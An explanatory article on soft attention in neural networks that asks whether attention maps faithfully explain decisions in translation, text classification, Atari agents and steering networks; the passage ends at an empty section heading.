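# Soft attention and whether its weights explain a system's decisions

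## What soft attention is and what an explanation has to do

Soft attention is a step inside a neural network that gives every part of the input a positive weight, with the weights summing to one, and passes on the weighted sum. The weights depend on the input and on what the network has computed so far, so they differ from one sentence to the next and even from one output word to the next. Researchers introduced the step for machine translation in 2014, and most large language models now rely on it. The weights are easy to extract, so people often display them as a heat map, or attention map, with the heavily weighted words or image regions in bright colours, and treat the map as an explanation of the system's decision. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights do explain a system's decisions.

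A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its inputs, including words, are represented as lists of numbers called vectors, which it processes in layers. Each layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a program measures the error in the network's output and computes the gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The program then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. The standard way to compute the gradient, backpropagation, works backwards from the output layer by layer, and it needs every step of the calculation to respond smoothly to small changes.

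### The bottleneck in translation

The neural translation systems that preceded attention used an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation one word at a time. Both were usually recurrent networks. A recurrent network stores information about the words it has processed in a vector, its internal state, and computes a new state at each word from the previous state and the new word. At the end of the sentence, the encoder passed the decoder a single vector, which was the same size however long the sentence was, and the decoder had to produce the whole translation from it.

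Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was the bottleneck, so they kept one vector per source word instead. Their encoder runs over the sentence forwards and backwards and joins the two internal states at each word. The resulting vector, the encoded input at that position, carries information about the whole sentence but emphasises that word and its neighbours. Before the decoder writes a word, a small extra network scores each encoded input against the decoder's current state. The scores become weights, and the decoder receives the weighted sum of the encoded inputs. The system learns to produce these weights by training on pairs of sentences, without labels showing which source word belongs to which translated word.

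Attention raised the score substantially on an English-to-French test set of 3,003 sentences, from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Both networks were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. A network with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.50. The older network's scores also fell steeply as sentences grew longer. In one example about a doctor's right to admit patients, it started well but translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that means "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated the clause correctly.

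Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) soon applied the idea to images in *Show, Attend and Tell*. An image network turned a photograph into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid, and a recurrent decoder wrote a caption from them. The weights over the grid depend on the decoder's internal state, and so on the words it has already produced. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence and introduced the transformer, in which each position in a layer takes a weighted sum over positions in the layer below. The original encoder had six layers, each with eight attention computations, or heads, running in parallel. A word passing through that encoder therefore has 48 sets of weights, whereas the 2014 decoder had one set for each word it wrote. To show a single attention map for a transformer, a researcher has to choose one of these sets or combine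 several.

### Soft and hard attention

Soft attention blends all parts of the input, while hard attention selects some parts and discards the rest. Xu and colleagues built both versions for captioning. The soft version multiplies each of the 196 vectors by its weight and adds the results, so every cell contributes at least a little. The hard version uses the weights as probabilities to draw one cell at random, then passes on only that cell's vector.

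Hard attention seems better suited to explanation than soft attention, because a cell that the network did not sample contributed nothing to that step. In this system, however, the decoder's starting state came from the average of all 196 vectors, so every cell had some influence before the network sampled the first one.

The main problem with hard attention is training it. A slight change in a score either leaves the selection unchanged or switches it abruptly to another cell, and backpropagation cannot work through an abrupt switch. Xu and colleagues had to sample selections and estimate the gradient from how probable the correct caption became under each, using further techniques to reduce fluctuation in the estimates. Soft attention needed only ordinary backpropagation, but its captions were not clearly better. On COCO, the largest of their three image collections, hard attention scored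 25.0 against 24.3 on the strictest BLEU measure, while soft attention led by 23.90 to 23.04 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions. Being easier to train is a good reason to prefer soft attention, but it has no bearing on whether the weights explain anything.

### How people came to read the weights as explanations

Translation researchers already had an idea of what an explanation should look like, which was a word alignment, a set of links between source and target. Older statistical systems produced an alignment with every translation because they assembled the translation from phrases, each of which came from a particular source phrase. The links were therefore part of how the translation was made. A network with soft attention has no such links, only weights spread over the whole sentence. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that an alignment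 in the older systems can count as an explanation of the translation, and that it is tempting to read attention weights the same way despite this difference.

Bahdanau and colleagues drew their weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and lighter squares for larger weights. Most of the light squares lay along the diagonal, as one would expect of two languages with similar word order. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", and there the largest weight jumped ahead to "Area" for the word "zone" and then moved back one word at a time. When "the man" was translated as "l'homme", both English words received weight for the article "l'", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. The researchers reported that the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

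Xu and colleagues also presented the attention maps from their captioning work as "an extra layer of interpretability", and recommended them especially for understanding mistakes. When the network wrongly captioned a photograph "A woman holding a clock in her hand", the map suggests which region it identified as a clock. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that more interpretable models might be a side benefit of the transformer, and observed that many attention heads appeared to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence.

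By 2016 the idea was familiar enough that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, gave it only a sentence in their survey of related work. They called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation and summarization, where the model aligns inputs with outputs. In translation, a bilingual reader can usually point to the source word for a translated word and compare the weights with it. A network that labels a film review as positive or negative produces one label for the whole text, so there is no corresponding word to compare the weights with. Researchers still came to use attention as an explanation for such tasks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, described attention as "often touted as affording transparency" across language processing, and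 Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found it common to assume that the weights identify what was important to the model.

Even in translation, attention weights do not always match word alignments. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested systems for six language directions. For each translated word, they checked whether the source word with the largest weight was the one a standard alignment program had picked. The two matched between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time in five directions, but only 14.9% of the time from German to English. The German-to-English weights seemed to be off by one position, although the translations were good.

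Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. They did remark that the encoder informs each word's vector with the context of the entire sentence, so the neighboring word's vector may contain what the decoder needs, but they did not test this possibility. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) traced part of the general mismatch to context words. Some weight goes to words that influence the translation but are not its counterpart, and closer agreement with the alignment does not always help the network predict the right word. A network can therefore translate well with weights that make a poor alignment, so the mismatch is not necessarily a fault in the network.

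### Faithful and plausible explanations

The main evidence that the early pictures explained anything was that they looked right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other, and there was little evidence that the early pictures were faithful.

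Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a useful but unfaithful explanation is an invented system that accompanies each answer with a heat map of the input text. The map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the maps than without them, because a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer. Those maps are plausible, and researchers who measured only how well users performed would judge the system a success, but the highlighted words had no part in producing the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation reports the model's reasoning.

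People cannot establish that a map is faithful by looking at it and approving of it. If they knew how the model had reached its decision, they would not need the explanation, so their approval can only measure plausibility. The French alignments and the captioned photographs may well be faithful, but agreement with intuition does not show it. The German-to-English weights look wrong to a bilingual reader, but they may still be an exact record of which vectors the decoder used.

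Jacovi and Goldberg also caution critics of attention that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation differs from the process. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than judge it simply faithful or unfaithful. That seems right, but researchers still need to specify what the explanation is supposed to be faithful to.

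### Three things a reader can take from a map

Suppose a network has a recurrent encoder and a single attention step just before the output. It labels the review "not a good film" as negative, and nearly all the attention weight falls on the position of "good". A reader could take the weights to show which positions the network read from, which words of the original input mattered, or why the network made that decision.

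The map is correct by construction as a claim about what the network read in this one step of the calculation. The network multiplied its encoded inputs by the weights and passed on the sum of the results, which consisted almost entirely of the vector at "good".

For the claim about relevance to hold, the vector at "good" must also stand mainly for the word "good", and words with larger weights must have more effect on the output through the weighted sum. Neither condition is guaranteed. A recurrent encoder can mix information about the preceding "not" into the vector at "good". If deleting "not" then turned the label positive, a word with almost no weight would have determined the label. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) make the general objection that attention weights describe one point in the computation, where the vectors may already mix information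 from several words. They argue that anyone who wants to rank the input words by importance should use methods that follow the whole path from input to output, such as measuring how the output responds when a word's vector changes.

It is easy to confuse how much a system reads from a location with how relevant that location is to its output. Xu and colleagues described a soft weight as the relative importance to give a location when blending the vectors together. The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes the same weight as the relative importance of the location to the next word. Only the first description is true by definition, because the second concerns the location's effect on the output rather than its share of the blend. Jain and Wallace opened a dispute in 2019 that is largely about the second description, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) continued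 it in reply.

The claim about reasons goes further still. Even if a method correctly ranks "not" and "good" as the two words that mattered, the ranking doesn't show how the network used them. The network may have combined them into a negation, or it may have learned that "not" tends to appear in bad reviews, in which case it could also label "not a bad film" as negative. Networks that work in these two ways could produce the same ranking for this review but would behave quite differently on others. This limit applies to every method that assigns one number to each word, including the ones that Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention, and they concede that such a list is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

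## How the weights are computed from the input and the internal state

A soft attention step scores each encoded input against a query, a vector that the network usually computes from its internal state, and then computes the weights from these scores. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and working through it shows what must be true for a large weight to indicate an important input.

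### From scores to a weighted sum

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the encoded inputs, q the query, and eₜ the score of position t. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … )

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. The network then computes the weighted sum c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …, and an output layer turns c into a decision, such as the next word of a translation or the label of a review.

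Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, while a position that scores 1 higher than another always gets about 2.7 times its weight. A position can therefore gain weight because its own score rose or because the other scores fell, and the attention map looks the same in both cases. The weights always sum to one, so some position has to receive weight even when nothing in the input matches the query.

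Softmax gives every position a weight above zero unless the designers rule a position out. Vaswani and colleagues did this in their decoder by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which stops the decoder from using words it has not yet produced. Other researchers have replaced softmax with functions that can assign weights of exactly zero.

The translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues compared each encoded input with the query and used the same vector in the weighted sum. A transformer instead multiplies each encoded input by two different learned matrices to get a key for the comparison and a value for the sum. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, treat this as the general case and the older design as the special case in which both matrices leave the vector unchanged. With separate keys and values, the weight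 depends only on the query and the keys, so a position's key can match the query very well even when its value makes no difference to the decision.

### The scoring formulas

Bahdanau and colleagues used what researchers now call the additive score:

eₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ convert the encoded input and the query into vectors of equal length so that the network can add them. In the 2014 network, the encoded inputs had 2,000 components and the decoder's state had 1,000. The function tanh maps each component of the sum to a value between −1 and 1. The dot product with v, a learned vector, then multiplies matching components and adds the products to give a single number.

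Without the tanh, the internal state q would have no influence on the weights. The score would be v·W₁hₜ + v·W₂q, and softmax would cancel the second term, which is the same at every position. Because tanh is nonlinear, the effect of q on a score depends on the encoded input hₜ it is combined with.

The scaled dot product, which Vaswani and colleagues chose for the transformer, is shorter:

eₜ = hₜ · q / √m

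Here m is the number of components in each vector. In a transformer, the key takes the place of hₜ. The score is high when the two vectors have large components of the same sign in the same places. The formula has no parameters of its own, so the layers that produce the vectors have to learn which vectors should match.

Dividing by √m keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance m, so with 64 components a typical score is around 8 or −8. If one position's score is 8 higher than another's, it gets about 3,000 times the weight. Dividing by √64 reduces that difference to 1. Without the division, nearly all the weight can fall on one position, where small changes in the scores barely affect the weights and the gradient used in training almost vanishes. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that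 these small gradients were why unscaled dot products did worse than additive scores on long vectors.

Brauwers and Frasincar list seven scoring formulas and report that researchers mostly choose between them by trial and error, except that they prefer dot products when speed matters. Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both of the formulas above and got generally comparable results, so the dispute they started does not depend on this choice. More importantly, neither formula includes the output layer. Training adjusts the parameters so that the resulting weights help the network's predictions overall, but the formulas do not measure how much a position will affect a particular decision.

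### An example worked by hand

For example, suppose three positions have the encoded inputs (2,0), (0,2) and (1,1), which serve as both keys and values, and the internal state is used directly as the query. The scores are unscaled dot products. The output layer multiplies the weighted sum by (½, −½), and a positive result means one decision and a negative result the other. Taken alone, the three encoded inputs would give +1, −1 and 0.

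| Internal state | Scores | Exponentials | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2, 0, 1 | 7.39, 1.00, 2.72 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | +0.58 |
| (0,1) | 0, 2, 1 | 1.00, 7.39, 2.72 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | −0.58 |

The output in the top row is 0.67 × 1 + 0.09 × (−1) + 0.24 × 0, or +0.58. When the state changes to (0,1), the first two positions swap weights and the decision reverses, although the input is the same. Dividing the scores by √2 would flatten the weights in the top row to 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28 without changing their order.

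An attention map would show the change correctly, with the bright patch moving from the first position to the second. But it would mislead readers about the third position, which adds nothing to the output even though its weight in the top row is almost three times that of the second.

### Where the query comes from

In the example, the state changed while the input stayed the same. Whether that can happen in a real system depends on where its query comes from.

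In the 2014 translation network, the query is the decoder's state just before it writes a word, so the weights change from word to word. A recurrent agent that plays a game can likewise use its current state as the query at each step. An attention map from such a system describes a single step, and the map for the next step may look quite different.

The query can also come from a second text. In the question-answering systems that Jain and Wallace tested, the query was an encoding of the question, and the weights applied to the passage containing the answer. They also tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These took the query from the sentence being judged. One example pairs the claim "a man is running on foot" with a long description of a man standing outside an ice cream shop with his bike. A different claim would produce a different query and so could change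 the weights on the description.

In a transformer, each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own query, which the network computes by multiplying the token's current vector by a third matrix. The network then compares the query with the keys of the tokens in the same text. The original translation transformer also has layers in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, much as in the 2014 network. The internal state of a transformer is the set of vectors at all positions, which every layer updates, rather than the single running state of a recurrent network.

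Some networks use a query that never changes after training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, applied attention to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences of the document. Serrano and Smith, who based their test models on this design, scored each encoded input hₜ by multiplying tanh(W₁hₜ + b) with a learned vector as the query, where b is a list of learned constants. Brauwers and Frasincar interpret such a query as a general question about which vectors contain the most important information. Because the query doesn't depend on a changing state, the same document always gets the same weights, and the reversal in the worked example could not happen. Findings about these classifiers don't automatically carry over to a system whose state changes from one step to the next.

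### Several heads at once

A transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so it computes its own weights over the same tokens. In the original transformer, each token had a vector of 512 components, which each of eight heads converted into a query, a key and a value of 64 components each. The layer joined the eight resulting sums end to end into a vector of 512 components and multiplied it by another matrix. The eight heads together took about as much computation as one full-sized head.

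Vaswani and colleagues used several attention heads so that the network could draw different kinds of information from different positions, which is difficult with one head because it blends everything into a single weighted average. But a heat map shows only one number per word, so the weights from the different heads must be reduced to one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the two usual methods, averaging a token's weights over the heads or taking the largest, and notes that their results can differ greatly.

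If one head gives two words the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each word, which describes neither head. The heads also aren't interchangeable, since each has its own values and its own part of the matrix that follows. A word can count in favour of a decision through one head and against it through another, and averaging the weights hides this.

Lopardo and colleagues show one review for which both ways of combining the heads ranked "popular" as the most important word. None of the other methods they compared ranked it first. These included several gradient-based methods and one that removes words and records how the output changes.

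### What each position adds to the decision

The simplest case has one head and a linear output layer, which means that the layer multiplies the weighted sum by a vector θ and does nothing more before the final conversion into a probability. The score for a decision is then θ·c. Since c is a sum, the dot product can be taken term by term:

θ·c = θ·(α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …) = α₁(θ·h₁) + α₂(θ·h₂) + …

Every position thus adds αₜ(θ·hₜ) to the score. The push of position t, θ·hₜ, is how strongly its encoded input favours the decision, or opposes it if negative. In the worked example, θ is (½, −½) and the pushes are +1, −1 and 0. Many of the networks in the dispute over attention have this form. Jain and Wallace describe their models with a single output layer of this kind, and Serrano and Smith's classifiers also end in a linear layer.

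Each weight is only one factor in a product, so Brauwers and Frasincar go too far in treating it as a direct measure of an encoded input's relative importance. A classifier with ten topics has a different vector θ for each topic but only one set of weights. A position can therefore raise the score for "sports" and lower the score for "politics" while having the same brightness on the attention map for both.

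The product of a word's weight and its push also appears in the results of LIME, a method that uses only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME replaces random selections of words in a text with a placeholder, records the outputs, and fits a linear formula that gives each word a coefficient. Lopardo and colleagues proved what these coefficients approach in a one-layer attention classifier, assuming long texts without repeated words. With a single head, a word's coefficient is roughly one and a half times the difference between two products. The first is the word's weight times its push. The second is the placeholder's weight times its push, calculated for a text made up only of placeholders. If the word's push is zero, its weight doesn't affect its coefficient.

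### When a weight ranks the inputs

The weights are guaranteed to rank the original inputs by how much they add to the decision only under three conditions.

The formula assigns weights to the vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, not to words. A vector's weight can be read as the weight of its word only if the vector carries nothing from other words. Recurrent encoders and transformer layers routinely mix words together, and once an earlier layer has mixed "not" into the vector at "good", the formula can't separate the two. Serrano and Smith avoided this difficulty by asking only whether the weights rank the encoded inputs by importance, which they considered the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet.

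If every position's effect on the decision before weighting is about the same size, the contributions rank in the same order as the weights. If the sizes differ, a position with a small weight can contribute more than one with a large weight. Softmax weights are all positive, so the weights don't show whether a word supports the decision or counts against it.

If this condition holds exactly, moving weight from one word to another doesn't change the output. For example, if every push is +1, the output is +1 however the network distributes the weights, because they sum to one. A word can be "important" because it has a large share of the sum or because it makes a difference when something changes. Here the weights still divide the score into larger and smaller shares, so they measure importance only in the first sense.

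In the 2014 translation network, information could reach the output without passing through the weighted sum. The output layer also used the decoder's state and the previous translated word. The decoder's starting state came from the backward-running half of the encoder at the first word, after that half had read the whole sentence. A source word could therefore influence the translation even if its position never received much weight.

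Transformers have a more direct bypass, called a residual connection. After each attention step, the layer adds the position's previous vector to the result. A token's content can therefore pass forward unchanged even when its own position gets almost no weight. Later layers apply non-linear functions, so the final output no longer divides neatly into one contribution per position. The condition is easiest to meet in a classifier that uses only the weighted sum, which is one reason such classifiers make good test cases.

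### How an input also changes the weights

Dividing the score into contributions treats the weights as fixed, but the network computes them from the same encoded inputs. An input therefore affects the output both by adding content to the sum and by helping to determine how much weight each position gets.

The product rule of calculus separates the two. When both factors of a product change slightly, the change in the product is the change in each factor times the other, added together. If pₜ stands for the push of position t, a small change in the encoded input hₜ has this effect:

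change in output = αₜ × (change in pₜ) + the sum over all positions s of pₛ × (change in αₛ)

The part before the plus sign is the direct effect. The rest is the effect through the weights, and it covers all positions because a weight gained by one must come from the others. If the score of position t rises by a small amount δ, its weight rises by αₜ(1 − αₜ)δ, and the weight of every other position s falls by αₛαₜδ. Multiplying these changes by the pushes and adding them up gives

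effect through the weights = αₜ(pₜ − y)δ

where y is the current output. A position with a higher score thus pulls the output towards its own push, and the pull is stronger the further that push lies from the current output.

In the top row of the worked example, the output is +0.58. Raising the score of the first position by a small δ changes the output by about +0.28δ, while raising the score of either of the others changes it by about −0.14δ. The second and third positions have the same effect despite their very different weights. The third contributes zero to the weighted sum, but raising its score lowers the output because the weight it gains comes mostly from the first. Deleting the third position would raise the output from 0.58 to 0.76, because softmax would share its weight between the two remaining positions.

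Lopardo and colleagues derived the exact gradient for their one-layer classifier. For every head, one part of the gradient runs through the attention weights, and the other is the weight αₜ times a term from the value matrix and the output layer. Both parts contain αₜ as a factor. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the correlation between attention weights and gradients, though they warn that it may not hold in deeper networks. When a position's value is close to the weighted average of all the values, the first part nearly disappears. That leaves the second part, whose term from the value matrix and the output layer can be negative where the weight is positive.

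However, a gradient describes only the effect of slight changes. In the top row of the example, the second position has a weight of 0.09. If a different word changed that position's encoded input from (0,2) to (4,0), its score would rise from 0 to 4 and its weight to 0.84. A small weight therefore shows that the network took little from the current word, but another word in the same place could still receive a large weight.

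A word can affect the output directly or by changing the attention weights, so researchers who compare attention with other measures of importance have to decide which effects to count. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients, which leaves only the direct effect. They did this because a heat map shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the network gives it that same weight. Their leave-one-out measure also counts the effect through the weights, since the network recomputes them after a word is removed.

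Transformers add a complication because a token's vector also supplies a query. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the gradient for a token's initial vector into contributions through its value, its key and its query. The value carries the direct effect, while the key and the query act through the weights. If a word occurs several times, each occurrence adds to the gradient. The formulas in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) show this for a single layer with a learned query, where the gradient has a direct part and a part through the weights. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the corresponding calculation for a transformer head, but cautions that an exact calculation doesn't mean the attention weights alone summarize what happens in training.

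### What the weights leave out about the state

The weights depend on the internal state but contain very little information about it. Each score reduces a comparison between two vectors to one number, and softmax then keeps only the differences between the scores.

In the worked example, the state (1,0) gives the scores 2, 0 and 1. The state (3,2) gives 6, 4 and 5, which are the same scores raised by 4, so the weights are again 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The state (0,−1) also produces these weights, so one cannot tell from the weights which of the three states the network was in. Real systems lose information in the same way. A decoder state with 1,000 components produces only one weight per source word, or twenty weights for a twenty-word sentence.

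Even a researcher who knew the state exactly would still have to find out how it arose. In the 2014 translation network, each new state depends on the previous state, the word the decoder has just written and the latest weighted sum, which itself depended on an earlier state. When the decoder gave a high weight to "Area" while writing "zone", the weights showed which encoded inputs it used, but not whether it used them because of the words already translated, the general patterns of French word order it had learned, or something else in its state.

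## Attention maps in game-playing agents and self-driving cars

An agent that plays a video game or steers a car makes many decisions a second, and each can depend on what happened earlier. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers built both kinds of agent with soft attention and used the attention maps to explain their behaviour. The weights in these agents depend on a running internal state, unlike those in the text classifiers with a fixed query. Almost everything an agent takes from the current image passes through one attention step. The researchers also tested some interpretations by changing the image or the weights, rather than relying only on whether the maps looked sensible.

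### How the Atari agent reads the screen

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's parameters to increase the rewards it collects. The screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide. An image network with its own memory of earlier frames turns it into a grid of 27 by 20 positions with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the key and the other 120 form the value.

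The order of terms doesn't affect a sum, so a weighted sum over the grid would lose track of where things are. To prevent this, the researchers attached 64 numbers to both the key and the value at every position, bringing the key to 72 numbers and the value to 184. The attached numbers follow fixed wave patterns across the screen and encode the location, whatever the screen shows.

A second recurrent network, the controller, chooses the actions. At each step, a small network converts the controller's state from the previous step into four queries, one for each of four attention heads. Each head takes the dot product of its query with all 540 keys, applies softmax, and sums the values using the resulting weights. The controller receives the four weighted sums, the queries, its previous action and the last reward. It then produces a probability for each possible action and an estimate of the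 score still to come.

The queries come from the controller's state at the previous step, so the current frame affects the attention weights only through the keys. The same keys can therefore give a different map when the controller's state is different, as in the worked example with three positions.

The controller has no other access to the current screen, so it lacks the kind of bypass that the 2014 translation network had. But the controller's state also holds information from earlier frames. If a ghost received a large weight half a second ago and the agent is still fleeing from it, the current map may not show the ghost.

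### Telling "what" from "where"

Each query and key has a content part and a location part, so every score is the sum of two dot products. If a query's location part is all zeros, it finds a kind of object anywhere on the screen, and the controller can read the object's position from the location numbers in the weighted sum. When the content part is all zeros instead, the query picks out a place, and the controller can use the content numbers to identify what is there. Most queries can mix the two, for example to find enemies in the top left corner.

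Mott and colleagues coloured their maps red where the content part of the score was larger and blue where the location part was larger. The colour reaches full strength at a difference of about 2.3, which softmax turns into a factor of ten. In the racing game Enduro, one head attended to the horizon until a car appeared and then followed the car, and its colour changed from mixed to red. Another head was mostly blue and stayed on the area in front of the player's car. A third was mostly red and followed the player's car and the score.

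These colours are harder to interpret than the weights. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output, so if the content part rose by 3 everywhere on the screen, the map would turn redder while the weights stayed the same. Red shows that the content part was larger than the location part at a position, but the location part may still have distinguished that position from the others.

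### Strategies in the maps

Most of the weight fell on things that matter in the game, such as the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, which both show a maze from above, the bright areas ran along paths the character could take next. If a ghost was on one path, the agent produced or followed another. The researchers interpreted this as planning ahead.

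They also found what they called tripwires. In Space Invaders, two small bright areas moved with the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed either one. In Breakout, the weight was spread around the ball until the ball passed a certain point, then narrowed to a spot on the ball's path. When the ball reached that spot, the paddle moved towards it.

An agent's next move may depend on a patch of screen staying empty. An attention map can show that the controller drew information from such a patch, known as a tripwire. Methods that alter part of the image and record how the output changes would not highlight the patch, because blurring an empty area changes almost nothing.

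It is less clear that the agent used the strategies the researchers described. They tested one interpretation by pasting an extra fish, an enemy in the game Seaquest, into the image at a time and place where fish never appeared during training. The attention weight moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the pixels, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responded to the object highlighted by the attention map rather than repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

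The evidence for tripwires and planning came from watching the attention maps alongside the gameplay. A comparable test of a tripwire would be to move a bullet to either side of the supposed line, keep everything else the same, and check whether the ship's response changes at the line.

Mott and colleagues compared their maps with the effects of blurring. They ran an agent for more than 200 frames, then blurred the last frame one small spot at a time and recorded how the action probabilities and the estimate of the future score changed. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the changes matched the attention maps well by eye. The action probabilities responded mostly to blurring directly around Pac-Man, where one head put its weight. The changes in the estimated score matched the map of another head, which put its weight further along the paths.

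This makes it less certain that the agent was planning. Training uses the estimated score to judge how well the agent is doing, but the agent picks its moves from the action probabilities. The long-range head may therefore have served mainly to predict the score. It could still have influenced later moves, because its sum also enters the controller's state, but the map of that head alone cannot show whether it did. The researchers cautioned that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

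Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) examined similar explanations of Atari agents in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They altered the games to test what researchers had inferred from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's output, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behaviour. All three types of map they evaluated were made by applying a method to an agent after training, so their results do not directly concern attention built into an agent. But inferring a strategy from a bright region is just as large a step when the map comes from attention weights, and the inference needs the same kind of test.

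### What attention did for the scores

The attention agent reached a median score of 407.1% over the Atari games, on a scale where a human player scores 100%. A comparison agent with neither attention nor a recurrent controller reached 284.5%, and one with a recurrent controller but no attention reached 45.0%. Both comparison agents had a deeper image network than the attention agent. The average scores were proportionally closer, at 1,649.0% for the attention agent, 1,479.5% for the agent with neither feature, and 1,222.0% for the agent with only the recurrent controller.

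The results vary widely from game to game. The attention agent scored 1,138.9% on Amidar, where the agent without recurrence scored 50.9%, but it scored only 12.3% on Chopper Command, where the other two scored in the thousands. The recurrent agent without attention hardly learned some games, including Pong, where it scored 2.0%. Its low median probably reflects failed training more than the value of attention. Still, the comparison supports the researchers' modest claim that an agent can have this bottleneck and remain competitive.

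Mott and colleagues also tested whether the queries need to come from the controller's state. They trained one agent with fixed queries and another whose weights depended only on the size of each key. On seven games, the median score was 541.1% for the original design and about 275% for each of the other two. They reported large drops on six games, but all three agents scored about 275% on Enduro, so the drops were clear on only five.

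The exception was Seaquest, where the agent with fixed queries scored 1,435.9% and the original design scored 28.2%. The researchers suggested that enemies in Seaquest appear in such a regular pattern that the game requires little sequential decision-making. However, the original design had scored 546.5% on Seaquest in the main comparison, so the results on any one game may be unreliable. The results across all seven games suggest that queries from the state usually help an agent play, but they don't show whether the maps explain its moves.

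In a further test, the researchers took trained agents, set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Over 15 runs per setting, the agents' scores were 88% of the original on Breakout, 89% on Ms. Pac-Man, 98% on Space Invaders and 116% on Seaquest. The uncertainties were 11 to 29 percentage points, so the results are compatible with either no loss or a moderate one.

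This is useful evidence that the agents did not depend heavily on the dark areas of the map. The evidence is weaker for heads whose weights were spread out, because many positions then have more than a tenth of the largest weight and are kept. The test also does not show which of the bright areas mattered.

### Attention in a steering network

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) had already asked that question about driving. Their network learned to predict the human driver's steering from video taken by a camera behind the windscreen. They trained and tested it on more than 1.2 million frames, about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways by day and in clear weather.

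A five-layer image network turned each frame, reduced to 80 by 160 pixels, into a 10-by-20 grid of vectors, each with 64 numbers. A small network used the previous state of a recurrent network to score each vector, and softmax converted the 200 scores into weights. The recurrent network then predicted the curvature of the car's path, which determines the steering angle given the car's speed and dimensions.

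Kim and Canny multiplied each vector by its weight, as in ordinary soft attention, but then laid all 200 weighted vectors end to end instead of adding them, because a sum would have lost the spatial information. The next layer receives the resulting 12,800 numbers and has separate parameters for each position, so it can amplify a position with a small weight and shrink one with a large weight. Two positions with identical vectors and weights can therefore affect the steering differently, whereas in a weighted sum all positions go through the same parameters afterwards.

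The table gives the average difference between the predicted and the actual steering angle on test recordings. Each range covers two networks without attention or three with attention.

| Recordings | Frames | Error without attention | Error with attention | Attended regions judged spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 2.54–2.58° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
| Hyundai centre at Berkeley | 80,180 | 1.27–1.57° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
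| Udacity | 650,690 | 4.12–4.15° | 4.15–4.19° | not reported |

Attention made little difference to accuracy, as Kim and Canny had hoped. However, they measured accuracy on recorded drives, where the network never controlled the car, so its mistakes could not build up.

The three networks with attention differed in how strongly training encouraged them to spread their weights over the image. The networks steered about equally well, but their maps looked noticeably different. A map therefore shows how one network steers rather than which parts of the road are needed for steering, so the maps can differ without any of them being wrong.

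### Causal filtering

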